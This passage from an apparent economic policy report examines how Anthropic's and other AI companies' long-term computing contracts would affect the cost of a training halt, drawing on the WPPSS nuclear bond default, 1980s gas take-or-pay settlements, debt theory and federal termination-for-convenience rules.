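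The utilities had reasons besides debt to continue. Some still feared a power shortage, and many hoped that Bonneville or its industrial customers would share the cost. A WPPSS employee who attended a meeting with Bonneville recalled the utilities threatening to pay what they owed and withdraw.

WPPSS stopped building when it could no longer borrow. In 1981 its underwriters said they could sell more bonds only if the utilities immediately began paying half the interest, which required amending every utility's agreement. Fourteen utilities, with about 8 percent of the shares, voted against the amendment. Others, with about 30 percent, wanted the rest of the region to share the risk first. WPPSS never got the amendment, and the extra $160 million it raised from the transfer and loans kept the projects going for only a few more months.

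### How the utilities got out

Chemical Bank, the trustee for the bondholders, sued the utilities in May 1982. A trial judge upheld the contracts that November. The first payments were due in July 1983, according to Financial History (2022).

In June 1983 the state supreme court ruled that 28 of the utilities had never had the authority to sign the agreement. They were nine Washington cities and 19 public utility districts, which are local government bodies that supply electricity. State law allowed them to buy electricity or own power stations, and the court held that they did neither under this agreement. It wrote that "the unconditional obligation to pay for no electricity is hardly the purchase of electricity."

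The 28 utilities did not own the plants, and the court found they had too little control over them for the arrangement to count as ownership. WPPSS's proposals generally took effect unless utilities with 20 percent of the shares objected within 15 days. South Carolina and several other states had passed laws expressly allowing this kind of contract, but Washington had not.

The court therefore released the 28 utilities because of who had signed the contracts, not because demand had fallen or the plants had become too expensive. Justice Robert Utter warned in a dissent that the decision could make future projects more expensive to finance.

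The other 60 utilities, mostly rural cooperatives, then asked to be released too. The 28 had been responsible for about 70 percent of the cost. In its second ruling in the dispute, *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (Rosellini 1984), the court held that losing the 28 had frustrated the purpose of the contract for everyone else, and that all parties had mistakenly believed the 28 could sign. This was an unusual success for the frustration defense, but the loss of co-signers responsible for most of the cost is a much stronger argument than a fall in demand.

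The bondholders also asked the utilities to return the money. The court refused because the money had gone to WPPSS, not the utilities. It added that the bondholders could have asked a court beforehand to confirm the utilities' authority. According to the SEC, WPPSS's lawyers had vouched for only 72 of the 88 agreements.

Some utilities were in serious trouble before the rulings. OPALCO, a small cooperative in Washington, estimated its share of the debt at $45 million over thirty years and expected to raise its rates by 60 percent. It filed for bankruptcy protection at the end of 1982. The GAO found that a federal agency that lent to rural cooperatives had told them to honor their WPPSS debts and implied that refusing could affect future loans, which the cooperatives still needed.

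### What the bondholders recovered

WPPSS defaulted on the $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. The bondholders had lost their contract claims against the utilities, but they had also sued for securities fraud, arguing that WPPSS and others had misled them. They eventually recovered some money through those suits.

A federal judge approved the distribution of $750 million to bondholders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Settlement Approved* (1989). An appeals court upheld the settlement in 1992, when the newspaper put the payout at about $800 million. Bondholders therefore recovered 33 to 36 percent of the bonds' face value.

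The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* gives a much lower figure, about 10 cents on the dollar. That figure may be based on a total that includes the interest bondholders never received. The court put the total cost of repayment, including interest, at about $7.2 billion, and $750 million is 10.4 percent of that.

The wait also reduced the settlement's value. If investors could have earned 8 percent a year elsewhere, $750 million in 1989 was worth about $470 million in 1983, or 21 percent of face value. The litigation was expensive too. Lawyers for the trustee had reportedly received $76 million by September 1988, when the fraud trial was just beginning.

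Fourteen utilities paid $181 million of one $226 million settlement agreement, Bonneville and the federal government paid $35 million, and the state paid $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *14 Utilities Reach Accord in WPPSS Trial*. The utilities expected any rate increases to be small. WPPSS's financial adviser and one of its law firms paid smaller amounts in separate settlements, the law firm through its insurers.

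Investors in projects 1, 2 and 3 did much better, even though WPPSS finished only one of those plants and mothballed the other two. In 1988, Bonneville was still meeting its commitments on about $6.2 billion of the projects' bonds, because it had effectively agreed to pay them from its own revenue. It had been raising its electricity rates since 1979 to cover the plants' rising costs, so electricity customers paid for two plants that gave them no power.

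Bonneville's backstop protected lenders, but it also made it easier for WPPSS to keep spending on project 1, a plant that the region did not need. WPPSS sold $750 million of bonds for the Bonneville-backed projects in September 1981 and another $850 million in February 1982, at interest rates above 15.4 percent, according to Financial History (2022). Work on project 1 continued until April 1982, almost a year after construction stopped on projects 4 and 5, which had weaker guarantees.

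### Gas that pipelines could not sell

After the gas shortages of the 1970s, interstate pipelines, which resold gas mostly to local utilities, signed long-term contracts with producers to secure supplies. When demand and prices fell in the early 1980s, the pipelines still had to pay the old prices for large volumes of gas, whether or not they took it. The D.C. Circuit (2008), a federal appeals court, wrote that pipelines had found these obligations "extremely onerous."

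The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made the problem worse before it helped to solve it. Order 436, issued in 1985, encouraged pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers, and it let customers of participating pipelines reduce the amount they had agreed to buy from the pipeline itself. Customers could leave for cheaper gas, while the pipelines' own purchase contracts remained in force. Anthropic would have a similar problem in a halt, because many of its customers can leave quickly but its minimum purchase commitments for computing last for years.

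In 1987 a federal court told the commission to deal with the take-or-pay problem. The commission responded with Order 500, which mainly did two things. If a producer wanted a pipeline to carry its gas to another buyer, the order let the pipeline demand that the producer credit that gas toward the take-or-pay minimum. It also let pipelines recover from their customers part of the cost of settling with producers.

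The credits did little. Pipelines received them for less than 2 percent of the gas they carried between April and September 1989, according to a survey by the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, which represents pipelines. The survey covered 24 pipelines that made 91 percent of US deliveries, and its results appear in Oil & Gas Journal's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (1990).

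Pipelines still faced $2.3 billion of unresolved claims at the end of September 1989, down from $2.7 billion in March. Several years of settlements had already reduced the total, so claims over the whole decade were much larger. Producers thought the remaining problem was smaller than the pipelines said. The pipelines had an interest in a high figure because they wanted more help from regulators, but they argued that the producers' survey left out many small companies.

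During those six months, pipelines settled claims for an average of 37 cents on the dollar. (The article's online text misprints this as "370.") The producers probably lost less than the other 63 cents, because they could often sell the gas to someone else at the lower market price.

New claims kept building up after pipelines settled old ones. Fourteen pipelines expected about $400 million in new claims in the last quarter of 1989. A pipeline that settled one year's bill but kept the contract could face another bill the next year. An AI company that expected a long halt would likewise need to change the minimums in its contracts for future years.

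### How regulators divided the bill

The commission encouraged pipelines to settle and then divided the cost, rather than simply canceling the contracts. The pipeline association argued that the commission could have used its existing powers to resolve between $900 million and $2.3 billion of the outstanding claims, but the commission declined to do so.

Under Order 500, a pipeline that agreed to bear between 25 and 50 percent of its settlement costs could recover an equal amount through fixed charges to its customers. It could collect anything left through a surcharge on all the gas it carried, including gas owned by others. If a producer settled a $100 million claim for $37 million, the parties would divide it as follows.

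| Who bears the cost | Pipeline bears 25% | Pipeline bears 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Producer, before reselling the gas | $63 million | $63 million |
| Pipeline's shareholders | $9.25 million | $18.5 million |
| Customers, through fixed charges | $9.25 million | $18.5 million |
| Customers, through the surcharge | $18.5 million | None |

Customers would pay between half and three-quarters of the settlement. This helped pipelines settle without going bankrupt, but it also gave them less reason to bargain hard. If a pipeline bore 25 percent of the cost, an extra $10 million for the producer would cost the pipeline's shareholders only $2.5 million.

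Some pipelines also sold gas to other pipelines and billed them for a share of the sellers' settlements. The buyers then tried to pass those charges on to their own customers. In a 1993 ruling on how pipelines could recover and bill these costs, Judge Wald observed that the move to new systems had "presented its own genre of problems."

### What share of a claim gets paid

The results varied mainly with the contract's validity and with who else had promised to pay.

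| Claim | Share recovered | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds for WPPSS projects 4 and 5 | 33–36% of face value, years late | Utilities, governments, advisers and insurers |
| Bonds for WPPSS projects 1, 2 and 3 | Bonneville was still meeting its commitments in 1988 | Bonneville's electricity customers |
| Gas claims settled from April to September 1989 | 37% on average | Pipelines and their customers |

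The similar figures for WPPSS and gas are probably a coincidence. The WPPSS bondholders received about a third from fraud suits after a court had thrown out their contracts. The gas producers' contracts were generally enforceable, but they accepted about a third to settle. They avoided years of litigation and could sell the gas again, so 37 cents on the dollar could leave them better off than a much larger claim that a pipeline might never pay.

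### How the AI contracts differ

The defense that released the 28 utilities would not help Anthropic or OpenAI, because it applies to bodies such as cities, which have only the powers their state gives them. A private company can sign almost any lawful contract its directors approve. The ruling would matter more if a state or local agency took over an AI company's leases during a halt. Lenders would then be wise to ask for legislation that clearly allowed the agency to pay for idle computing.

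AI companies are also less able to pass on their losses. Utilities could raise rates for households that had no other supplier, and the pipelines' regulator was willing to let them add charges to customers' bills. If Anthropic raised its prices to pay for idle chips, its customers could leave. Its shareholders would therefore bear the first losses, followed by suppliers and lenders, unless a government agreed to help.

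Renegotiation should be easier with fewer parties. WPPSS needed 88 utilities to agree, and about 24,000 bondholders later joined the lawsuits. Anthropic could renegotiate its three largest cloud minimums separately with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But with fewer buyers, each one also matters more. OpenAI accounts for almost half of Oracle's order book, so its default could do as much damage as the loss of dozens of utilities.

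Unlike most of the gas producers and bondholders, some AI suppliers own part of their customer, which gives them a reason to settle. If Amazon accepted 37 cents on the dollar for the $4 billion of unused computing in the earlier example, it would give up about $2.5 billion, or about 1 percent of the value of its stake in Anthropic. Most landlords and lenders have no such stake, so they may hold out for more.

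The 37-cent figure is still a poor forecast for AI contracts. Gas that a pipeline doesn't take can stay in the ground until the producer finds another buyer, but a cloud provider can't store unused computing time, and its chips lose value while idle. In a joint halt, Amazon would have few other buyers, so it would have little reason to accept a discount unless Anthropic could not pay the full amount.

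AI companies would also have more to lose by refusing to pay than the utilities did. The utilities could get nothing from Projects 4 and 5 once construction had ended. During a training halt, Anthropic would still need its suppliers' chips to serve the customers whose payments would fund any settlement. The suppliers could threaten to cut off access to those chips, much as the cooperatives' lender could threaten to withhold future loans.

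The WPPSS utilities could put off their payments for years by continuing to build. That incentive to keep going is weaker in the AI contracts, because Anthropic owes its cloud minimums whether it trains or not. Continuing to train would help Anthropic pay only if the new models brought in more revenue than they cost.

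## Comparing the cases: the cost of a halt and the pressure to resume

The contracts and precedents differ in who owes money, whether anyone else can use what the payer no longer needs, and who bears the loss.

| Who owes whom | For how long | Can anyone resell or reuse it? | Exit right | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments | To 2033–2036 | Anthropic can use the computing for inference | Only if the supplier seriously breaches or, at Microsoft, has not delivered | Anthropic |
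| Anthropic owes SpaceXAI for computing | Into 2029 | SpaceXAI can look for other customers | 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX |
| Anthropic owes rent on Broadcom's chips | Five years | Anthropic can use them for inference, or the owners can sell them | None reported | Anthropic, then Broadcom and junior lenders |
| OpenAI owes Oracle for computing | About five years | OpenAI can use it for inference | Probably none | OpenAI, then Oracle |
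| Oracle owes its landlords rent | 15–19 years | Oracle can look for other customers | None, though late delivery may delay the rent | Oracle, then the landlords' lenders |
| Meta owes the Hyperion venture rent | Four years, plus a 16-year guarantee | Hard to re-let in a joint halt | At the end of each term, if Meta pays the guarantee | Meta up to a cap, then investors |
| CoreWeave's subsidiary owes its lenders | To November 2031 | Lenders can take over the chips and contracts | None, though CoreWeave can repair breaches with its own cash | CoreWeave, then lenders |
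| Data centers owe for power and power lines | 12–20 years | Often the power, but not the lines | In Ohio, after eight years, with a fee or long notice | The data center, then other electricity customers |
| Nvidia owed suppliers for H20 parts | Probably months | Some of them, slowly | None | Nvidia |
| A car dealer owed rent in wartime | Five years | The landlords allowed subletting | None, and the court refused one | The dealer |
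| A potash mine owed a pipeline for gas | The last 18 months of the contract | The pipeline resold it at a higher price | A clause that adjusted the minimum | Hardly anyone |
| 88 utilities owed for two nuclear plants | Decades | No | None, but a court voided the contracts | Bondholders, who lost about two-thirds |
| Gas pipelines owed producers | Years | Producers could resell at a lower price | None, but many producers settled | Producers, pipelines and their customers |

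Written exit rights are rare. The clearest one, in Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, would move the loss to SpaceX. In the older cases, payers escaped only when a court found something unusual in the contract or the seller agreed to take less.

Sellers lost the least when they had another buyer. The mine's gas supplier had one, but investors in the unfinished nuclear plants had nothing useful to sell. In a joint halt, sellers of computing would have few other buyers.

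A twelve-month halt costs Oracle one year's rent on a lease whether the lease has two years left or fifteen, so a long contract isn't necessarily the most dangerous one in a short halt.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

Suppose Anthropic halts training on January 1, 2027. Its payment schedule totals $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 and about $380.9 billion for the rest of the period to the end of 2030. The estimates below spread each total evenly over its period, though actual payments probably start lower and rise as leases begin.

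The schedule already contains the cloud minimums and the leases, so adding them would count them twice. It very probably contains the payments to SpaceXAI too. The three cloud minimums together average about $34 billion a year and SpaceXAI costs about $37 billion, and the sum of $71 billion almost equals the schedule's first-year total. The match is partly luck, because the schedule also covers chip leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total commitments at that time came under arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions.

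Anthropic could stop paying SpaceXAI by about the end of June 2027 if it gave notice as soon as the contracts allowed. The original agreement cost $1.25 billion a month and ran through May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. The enlarged agreement costs about $3.1 billion a month, and its mid-2029 end date in the table is an assumption.

| Year | Scheduled payments | SpaceXAI payments avoided | Left to pay |
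|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $82 billion | $19 billion | $63 billion |
| 2028 | $117 billion | $37 billion | $80 billion |
| 2029 | $117 billion | $19 billion | $98 billion |
| 2030 | $117 billion | none | $117 billion |

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, before stock-based pay and the donation charge. Its costs on that basis were about $14.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for computing. The other $4.6 billion comes to about $18 billion a year at that rate.

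At the end of September, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it sold the 801 million new shares it had planned at the final price of $83, it raised another $66 billion before expenses, for a total of about $198 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) expected the offering to lift the company's reserves to well over $200 billion. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) includes a credit line in the company's $146.6 billion of liquidity. The $198 billion total leaves it out because banks may not lend freely to a company in a halt.

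Nobody knows how much revenue would remain. The next table assumes that revenue stays at $68 billion a year in a joint halt, falls by half if Anthropic halts alone, and falls to zero in a full shutdown. It also assumes that a shutdown cuts other costs by half.

| | Joint halt | Anthropic alone | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $68 billion | $34 billion | none |
| Fixed payments in 2027 | $63 billion | $63 billion | $63 billion |
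| Other costs per year | $18 billion | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| Shortfall in 2027 | $13 billion | $47 billion | $72 billion |
| Shortfall in 2028 | $30 billion | $64 billion | $89 billion |
| How long $198 billion lasts | Past the end of 2030 | About 3 years | About 2 years and 4 months |
| How long $132 billion lasts | About 3 years and 7 months | About 2 years and 3 months | About 1 year and 8 months |

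Anthropic could therefore afford a twelve-month halt of any of the three kinds. If it shut down completely and kept paying SpaceXAI all year, it would use about $91 billion in 2027, much less than it held before it sold shares to the public.

A longer halt depends on more assumptions. Each row below changes one part of the joint-halt case and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the joint halt | How long $198 billion lasts |
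|---|---|
| Revenue of $80 billion a year | Past the end of 2030, with $88 billion left |
| Revenue falls by a quarter | About 3 years and 8 months |
| Revenue falls by half | About 3 years |
| Revenue falls by three-quarters | About 2 years and 6 months |
| Anthropic keeps paying SpaceXAI | About 3 years and 6 months |
| Another $40 billion a year falls due from 2028 | About 3 years and 3 months |

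The $80 billion comes from Sacra's *Anthropic* and is an estimate of annualized revenue at the end of October 2026. The extra $40 billion a year is for computing that has no fixed price and is not in the schedule. Anthropic expects this computing to cost $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver it. The row is based on even deliveries from 2028 to 2031.

Revenue has the largest effect and is the hardest number to predict. Anthropic would have no shortfall in 2027 with revenue of $81 billion, and none in 2028 either with $98 billion. Several bad results together would matter much more than any one of them. Anthropic's cash would last a little under two years if revenue halved, it kept SpaceXAI, and the extra payments fell due.

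A later halt could be harder for Anthropic to survive, because by then it might have spent the money from its share sale on a major expansion. It would also have more revenue to lose.

### How much the contracts add to the cost

This comparison uses an invented figure of $120 billion for Anthropic's 2027 revenue without a halt. In a joint halt, Anthropic would lose $52 billion of revenue and avoid $19 billion of payments to SpaceXAI, for a net cost of $33 billion that year. The net cost would be $67 billion if Anthropic halted alone and $92 billion in a full shutdown. These figures exclude the $63 billion of remaining fixed payments, which Anthropic owes with or without a halt.

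Anthropic would save far more in a halt, however, if it could hand back the chips it didn't need. Serving customers took roughly 27 percent of its computing bill by the earlier estimate, or about $11 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic paid only for that computing, it would have $39 billion left over in a joint halt after $18 billion of other costs. Under its contracts, it would instead be $13 billion short, a difference of $52 billion.

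The $11 billion is a rough figure, and Anthropic would keep some computing for safety research. Still, the comparison shows how a company with a popular product could lose money by halting frontier training. Most of the burden comes from contracts sized for future training and growth, because existing customers need far less computing.

### The argument that companies would have to resume

In June 2026, before most of these figures were public, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argued that Anthropic's computing contracts were "written around the brake never being pulled." The argument that such contracts would force a company to resume training has five premises:

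1. The obligations survive a halt.
2. Revenue or outside funding falls.
3. Cash runs short.
4. The company and those it owes press to resume.
5. Their pressure works.

Most of the obligations would survive. Courts rarely excuse payments, and Tully counts about 70 percent of the $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Suppliers could agree to take less, as the gas producers did, but Anthropic couldn't credibly threaten to default while it had nearly $200 billion in the bank. It would probably get better terms only after it had spent much of that money.

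### Whether revenue would fall

An AI company could use its idle training chips to serve more customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. Anthropic also says demand for its computing has historically exceeded its supply. If so, Anthropic's revenue could rise at first under a training halt, because it could serve customers it had been turning away or limiting.

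The effect would be much weaker if every company did the same. Gan, an economist, finds that at least 73 percent of one frontier lab's computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that computing were sold to customers instead, they would have about 3.7 times as much as before. Companies would almost certainly have to cut prices to sell that much.

Revenue would rise or fall depending on how much more computing customers bought at the lower price. In Gan's model, the value customers get rises with the square root of the computing they use, so four times the computing is worth twice as much. If revenue followed the same rule, 3.7 times the computing would bring in almost twice the revenue, at a little over half the price per unit. But if customers bought only twice as much computing after prices fell by two-thirds, revenue would drop by a third. The square-root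 rule is an assumption, so it can't show which result is more likely.

Prices have already started to fall. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, but during a boom when new models kept attracting customers.

Some of the chips may not suit customers. Gan notes a warning in the prospectus that if Anthropic's needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't fit them.

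A joint halt would protect each company from its rivals' new models, but the companies would still compete. Once models stopped improving, customers might see less difference between them and choose the cheapest, including free ones from developers outside the agreement.

Outside funding would probably fall more than revenue. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a calculation by PitchBook, a financial data company, that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its valuation at the time of $965 billion. A company whose revenue stayed at $68 billion would be worth far less to investors and could raise money only on poor terms. Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, so it depends less on investors' mood than it did in the spring.

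### When chips that are already paid for make training cheap

Anthropic's reserves make a cash crisis unlikely in the first year of a halt. CoreWeave's reserves are much smaller, but its loans would be safe as long as its customers kept paying for their idle chips.

A company might want to resume long before anyone missed a payment. In theory, payments it owes whether or not it resumes should not affect the choice. If a new model would bring in $10 billion and cost $3 billion in extra electricity and staff, training it is worthwhile whether the company's other debts are zero or $60 billion. A manager who resumed training just to avoid "wasting" a lease would be making a mistake, though a common one.

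But the contracts also lower the additional cost of training. Suppose the same model needs $12 billion of computing and $3 billion of other spending. A company that rents computing by the hour would spend $15 billion to earn $10 billion, so it would stay halted. A company that already owes the $12 billion would spend only $3 billion more to earn the same $10 billion, leaving it $7 billion better off than if it stayed halted. This incentive exists from the first day of a halt, even for a company that is rational and not short of cash.

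The incentive is weaker if the idle chips have another use. If customers would pay $12 billion for the same computing, the company would give up that money by training, and the new model would no longer be worth its cost. The temptation would therefore be greatest in a joint halt with a glut of computing, when idle chips could earn very little. Each company would know that its rivals faced the same temptation, so a joint halt would need some way to check that everyone was keeping to it.

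### What creditors would ask for

Creditors want to be paid, and a company doesn't have to train new models to pay them. If the company has steady revenue, a creditor might even prefer that it not train a new model, since training uses cash and might not produce enough extra revenue to replace it.

If the customer couldn't pay, creditors would have to choose between demanding the full amount and renegotiating. CoreWeave's lenders were patient when a data center was late, but they could expect to be paid soon. In a halt with no end date, creditors might ask the customer to resume training as part of a deal, especially if it had nothing else to offer.

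Suppliers to the whole industry would have more reason to oppose a halt. Nvidia and Broadcom depend on new orders, so they would lose chip sales even if every AI company paid its existing bills. Renegotiating old contracts would not help them much.

Even so, a company with a financial interest in training won't always defend it, as Amazon showed when it took its concerns about Fable to the White House.

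### Whether their pressure would work

Outside shareholders would have little power to force Anthropic to end a halt, and some of its business partners would have even less. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its Class N stock "are primarily strategic business partners," and those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. To press for an end to the halt, these partners would have to rely on their contracts and on persuasion.

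The contracts would give suppliers and Google a good deal of influence if Anthropic ran short of money. A supplier could refuse to delay a payment, and Google could withhold financing if Anthropic missed its revenue targets. These threats would matter much less while Anthropic could pay its bills, which it could do for at least two years in most of the examples above.

If a government had ordered the halt, the pressure to resume would have to sway officials. Nvidia and Anthropic both persuaded the government to relent, but neither was in danger of failing, so their cases provide little evidence of how debt would influence officials.

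The nuclear plants give better evidence about debt. They show that debt can delay the decision to stop, but a shortage of new money can make stopping unavoidable. The cost of termination helped to keep WPPSS building for at least a few extra months. Investors later refused to lend more, which ended construction, and no creditor managed to restart it.

The argument is therefore weakest for a twelve-month joint halt, when revenue might hold up and the largest companies could pay their bills. It is much stronger for a long halt by one company that is losing customers. In a long joint halt, chipmakers and smaller cloud companies would probably apply pressure before Anthropic's own creditors did.

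### What economists' theories of debt predict

Economists have studied how debt changes a company's choices, and three well-known theories give different predictions for a halt.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why the owners of an indebted company may take bad risks. Suppose a company owes $100 billion. A safe plan would leave it with $100 billion, which would all go to creditors. A risky plan has an even chance of producing $160 billion or nothing. The risky plan is worth only $80 billion on average, but the owners prefer it because they have a chance of keeping $60 billion and can't lose more than they have already put in.

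An AI company close to default might likewise resume training in the hope that a new model would save it. The theory assumes that managers act for the owners, that the owners have limited liability, that creditors can't prevent the gamble through covenants or supervision, and that the debt is large enough to leave the owners little to lose. Anthropic's owners have a lot to lose, since Sacra values the company at $1.5 trillion. The theory fits a struggling neocloud or a company late in a long halt much better.

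Myers (1977), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, predicts almost the reverse. Suppose the company owes $100 billion but its assets are worth only $60 billion. Its owners could invest $30 billion in a project that would bring in $50 billion, raising the company's value to $110 billion. The project is worth $20 billion more than it costs. But creditors would take the first $100 billion and leave the owners only $10 billion in return for their $30 billion, so the owners would refuse to invest. Economists call this problem debt overhang.

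A heavily indebted AI company might therefore struggle to raise the money to resume training, even if training had become safe and profitable. It might also cut spending on safety research, whose benefits take longer to arrive. Myers assumes that the new money comes from shareholders, that managers serve those shareholders, and that the company can't easily renegotiate the old debt first. If creditors agreed to reduce the debt, the company could resume training, and both creditors and shareholders could gain.

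The two theories can both be right because they concern different kinds of spending. An indebted company may be willing to gamble with resources it already has but not to invest new ones. Take-or-pay contracts make the gamble easier because the company has already promised to pay for the chips. A frontier model that needs a new campus or billions in new investment would be harder to start.

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, model two rival companies that choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. Owners with limited liability care mostly about good outcomes, because creditors bear much of the loss in bad ones. If extra output is most profitable when demand is strong, each company produces more after it borrows. Both then compete harder and earn less than if neither had borrowed.

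If one AI company halted alone, this theory suggests that indebted rivals would use the chance to expand. The theory assumes that companies compete by choosing how much to produce, rivals can see each other's debts, and extra output is most valuable in good times. If companies compete mainly on price, debt can have the opposite effect. AI companies compete on both output and price, since they commit to computing years ahead but can change prices quickly. A binding joint halt would remove the option to expand training, although companies could still compete hard for customers.

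### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time. That commitment would have tested whether a company would halt at its own expense. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes two reasons the company gave for the change. The first was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that its models had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

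An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still gives this competitive reason, warning that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Some of its commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy's explanation for the change does not mention leases, minimum payments or debt.

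The timing is also evidence against contracts as the main cause. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced were at most about $105 billion, less than an eighth of the total it reported in November 2026. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon began in April and May, after it had dropped the commitment.

The company may already have been planning those contracts, and a promise to pause could have worried the suppliers and investors it needed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic weakened its policy in several steps, each at a higher valuation. It also reports that a prediction market's odds of the company ever pausing fell from roughly a third to about 2 percent. The timing is consistent with financial pressure, but equally with competition, which was increasing over the same period.

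Competition and contracts are hard to separate as reasons against a halt. If Anthropic halted alone, customers might leave for better models, and it would have less revenue to pay its suppliers. A manager who worries about falling behind may be thinking about safety research, lost sales or both. Companies may also prefer to talk about competitors in public, since admitting that they can't afford to stop would alarm investors and critics.

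Williams and Freund were less worried by the change than some others were, because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The original policy had an escape clause, and Anthropic never had to choose between using it and stopping training. Its decision in February is therefore evidence that the company wanted to avoid a costly promise, not that creditors had made the promise impossible to keep.

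In June, while the Google and Amazon minimums were running, Anthropic still said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). It had confidentially filed its plan to go public only days earlier. Its fixed obligations didn't stop it from supporting a possible joint halt, but supporting the option cost much less than halting would. Whether those obligations would keep Anthropic from halting would be tested only if its rivals and governments agreed on terms.

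### Computing that keeps arriving during a halt

Suppliers would continue to deliver chips and buildings under signed contracts while training was on hold. When the halt ended, companies would have more computing power than when it began, and could make up part of the lost time.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab whose computing doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab puts half of its computing into capability research and reaches its final milestone in 18 months. After a year's delay it has four times as much computing, so it can follow the same path with a quarter of the original share:

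*share needed = 50% ÷ 4 = 12.5%*

The lab would then reach every milestone exactly a year late, with much more computing free for other work. If it again put half of its computing into capability research, it could go faster. Gan's scenario assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing, so four times the computing makes research twice as fast. On those assumptions, the 18-month path would take about 11 months, so a twelve-month halt would delay the final milestone by only about five months.

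Anthropic's contracts suggest slower growth in computing than Gan assumes. Its scheduled payments rise 66 percent, from $70.7 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion. If its computing grew by the same percentage and Gan's square-root rule held, research would run about 29 percent faster after the halt. The gain could be larger because each dollar tends to buy more computing over time. It would be smaller if Anthropic canceled its SpaceXAI contract to save cash.

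Idle computing could also make the halt more useful. Anthropic would owe for most of its chips anyway, so using them for safety research would cost it only electricity, some staff time and whatever customers would have paid for the computing. In Gan's scenario, a lab that first puts all its computing into safety research and then follows the same path as a full-speed lab cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

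Those probabilities come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and from an assumption about how much safety researchers can achieve with more computing, which nobody has measured. A lab that served no customers while it did safety research would also lose the revenue it needed to pay for its chips, just as it would in a full shutdown. Anthropic could more easily afford to keep serving customers and give only its idle training chips to safety researchers.

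A halt that also stopped new chip deliveries would leave companies with less computing power to speed up AI development afterward. But it would also cost chipmakers sales they had counted on, and developers might have to leave buildings half-finished while interest built up on their loans.

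## Contract terms and public support that would make a halt cheaper

US government agencies can end most of their purchasing contracts at any time because they write in a right of termination for convenience. This is much stronger than any termination right Anthropic has with Google or Amazon. The right dates from the end of the Civil War, when the Navy suspended orders for equipment it no longer needed. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience*.

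### What the government pays when it cancels

*Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), a standard Federal Acquisition Regulation clause for fixed-price contracts, lets an agency end all or part of the work if it decides this is in the government's interest. The contractor must then stop work, cancel its own orders and try to sell what it has bought.

In return, the contractor recovers its costs on the canceled work, a reasonable profit on the work it has done, and the expense of settling up, including with subcontractors. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Additional Principles for Fixed-Price Contracts Terminated for Convenience*, it receives no profit on work it has not done and no damages for wider losses. If the contract was going to lose money, the contractor gets no profit and bears part of the loss.

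Suppose a cloud provider agrees to supply the government with computing for $1 billion a year for five years. It spends $400 million getting ready, and then the government cancels. The provider would receive $450 million, which covers its spending, a 10 percent profit on that spending, and $10 million of settlement costs. If it sold some of the equipment for $150 million, the government would pay only $300 million. A take-or-pay customer with a minimum of $1 billion a year would still owe $5 billion over the five years, though it could use the computing.

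Rented computing would probably count as a commercial service, which has a shorter termination clause. Under that clause, the agency pays the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. There is a lot of room to dispute which charges are reasonable. *SWR, Inc* (Hartman, 2014), a ruling by a military contract appeals board, describes a company that claimed more than $3 million after the Army canceled a vehicle storage contract before placing a single order. The wording may change, since the Department of Energy (2025) has published replacement text for the termination rules.

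Federal multi-year contracts, which normally last up to five years, cap in advance what the government would pay to cancel. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Multi-year Contracting* rules, the agency sets a cancellation ceiling for each year after the first. The ceiling is the most the supplier can recover for one-time costs, such as special equipment, that it had planned to spread over the whole contract. It falls as the supplier delivers. In the regulation's example, one-time costs are 10 percent of the price, and the ceiling falls from 7 percent in the second year to 1 percent in the fifth.

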